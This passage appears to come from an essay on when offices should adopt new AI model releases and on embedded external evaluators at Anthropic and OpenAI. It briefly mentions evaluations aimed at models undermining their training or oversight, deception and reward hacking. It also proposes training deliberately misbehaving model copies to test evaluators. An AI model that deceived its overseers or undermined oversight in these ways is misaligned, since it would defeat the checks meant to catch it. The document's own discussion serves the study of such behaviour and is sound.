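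The office can also save effort by testing less and following a simple rule. The simplest is always to use the newest model. Suppose a new one arrives every ten weeks, in which time the office handles 5,000 claims, and the change in accuracy from one model to the next has a standard deviation of three points. A perfect test would let the office keep the old model whenever the new one is worse:

| Average gain per release | Chance that the new model is worse | Failures a perfect test would prevent in ten weeks |
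|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 60 |
| 1 point | 37% | 38 |
| 3 points | 16% | 12 |

With an average gain of one point, 117 hours of grading would prevent at most 38 failures, or about one for every three hours. Always taking the newest model then makes sense if failures are minor and easy to correct, but it is a poor choice if gains are small and irregular, as they were in Li and Li's simulations.

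Skipping releases makes sense when switching itself is expensive, for example because staff have to rewrite instructions and learn the new model's habits. If every release is one point better, the office has 50 more failures every ten weeks for each release it is behind. If a switch costs as much as C failures, using every k-th release has an average cost per release of

50 × (k − 1)/2 + C/k

which is lowest near k = √(2C/50). When a switch costs as much as 100 failures, the office should use every second model. At 400, it should use every fourth, and keep each for 40 weeks. The Anthropic and OpenAI models in the earlier table that customers reach through a programming interface all last that long. The office also has time to collect 2,000 graded results on each.

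A staged rollout limits the harm if a new model turns out to be much worse. The office could give the new model 5% of its claims for two weeks, 25% for the next two, and then everything. If the new model is 20 points worse, and the office notices after two weeks either way, the staged plan causes 10 extra failures and an immediate switch causes 200. If the new model is one point better, the delay causes 17 failures that an immediate switch would have prevented. The staged plan therefore leads to fewer expected failures if the chance of getting the worse model is above about 8%. If the better model would be five points better instead of one, the delay causes more failures, and that chance has to be above 31%.

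Limiting the number of claims does not limit the harm from a single one. With the model that leaks medical files once in a million claims, the expected loss over the first 50 claims is only £1,000, but a single leak would cost £20 million. To cap the loss, the office has to keep the model away from the files until there is other evidence that it is safe, such as a test with invented customers. Limiting miles works better for Waymo because each crash involves only a few people.

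### Evaluators inside the companies

Publishing shared tests lets offices avoid much of the repetition in comparing AI systems. If a thousand offices each spent 233 hours on the same comparison, they would use 233,000 hours to answer one question. Each office still has to check how the systems handle its own kind of work, and outsiders can't answer questions about a developer's safety without access to the company.

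External evaluators also need access early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that tests of the finished model could not have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss risks from a company's internal use of models before release, and risks that depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures.

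On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic requires them to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the right to require that certain sensitive findings be redacted.

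The first results of this arrangement came on November 5, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's review of Anthropic's February report on a related question did not appear until May 8, so inside access may have shortened the delay considerably. But the study states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected important evidence. Readers know how much is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

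OpenAI followed on November 16 with four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' training or oversight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain the limits of its work in public an essential part of the agreement.
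- Transluce is spending six weeks on site. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and the work they plan, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

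The length of these projects matters too. At its usual pace, OpenAI will probably release one or two main models during Apollo Research's four-month project. Transluce's six-week project fits between releases, and a review of OpenAI's tests should stay useful for as long as the company keeps using them.

### Who checks the evaluators?

An office that relies on METR's judgement has to learn whether to trust METR instead of whether to trust the model. This is partly an improvement, because METR's record continues when a model is withdrawn. But that record grows slowly. Telling an evaluator that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time would take about 33 verdicts, at the usual 95% confidence and 80% power, or five and a half years at six verdicts a year.

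They would also need to know which verdicts were right. If an evaluator judges ten models to be low-risk and no catastrophe follows, the rate of catastrophe after such verdicts could still be as high as about 26%, by the same calculation as the rule of three. The absence of a catastrophe also doesn't prove that the risk was low.

More specific claims are easier to check. METR judged in June that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. Anyone with access to the model could try it on such projects and report the results within months. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes report that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second team can repeat a test, it can find an error without waiting for an accident.

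A developer could test evaluators faster by planting faults in models. It would train some copies of a model to misbehave, mix them with normal copies, and ask evaluators to find the bad ones without telling them how many there are. Anthropic has already trained misaligned models for its own research. Running thirty-three such trials in parallel might take weeks instead of years, and the developer would know the right answers from the start. The main weakness is that planted faults may be easier to find than faults that training produces by accident, so evaluators who do well in these trials could still miss accidental faults.
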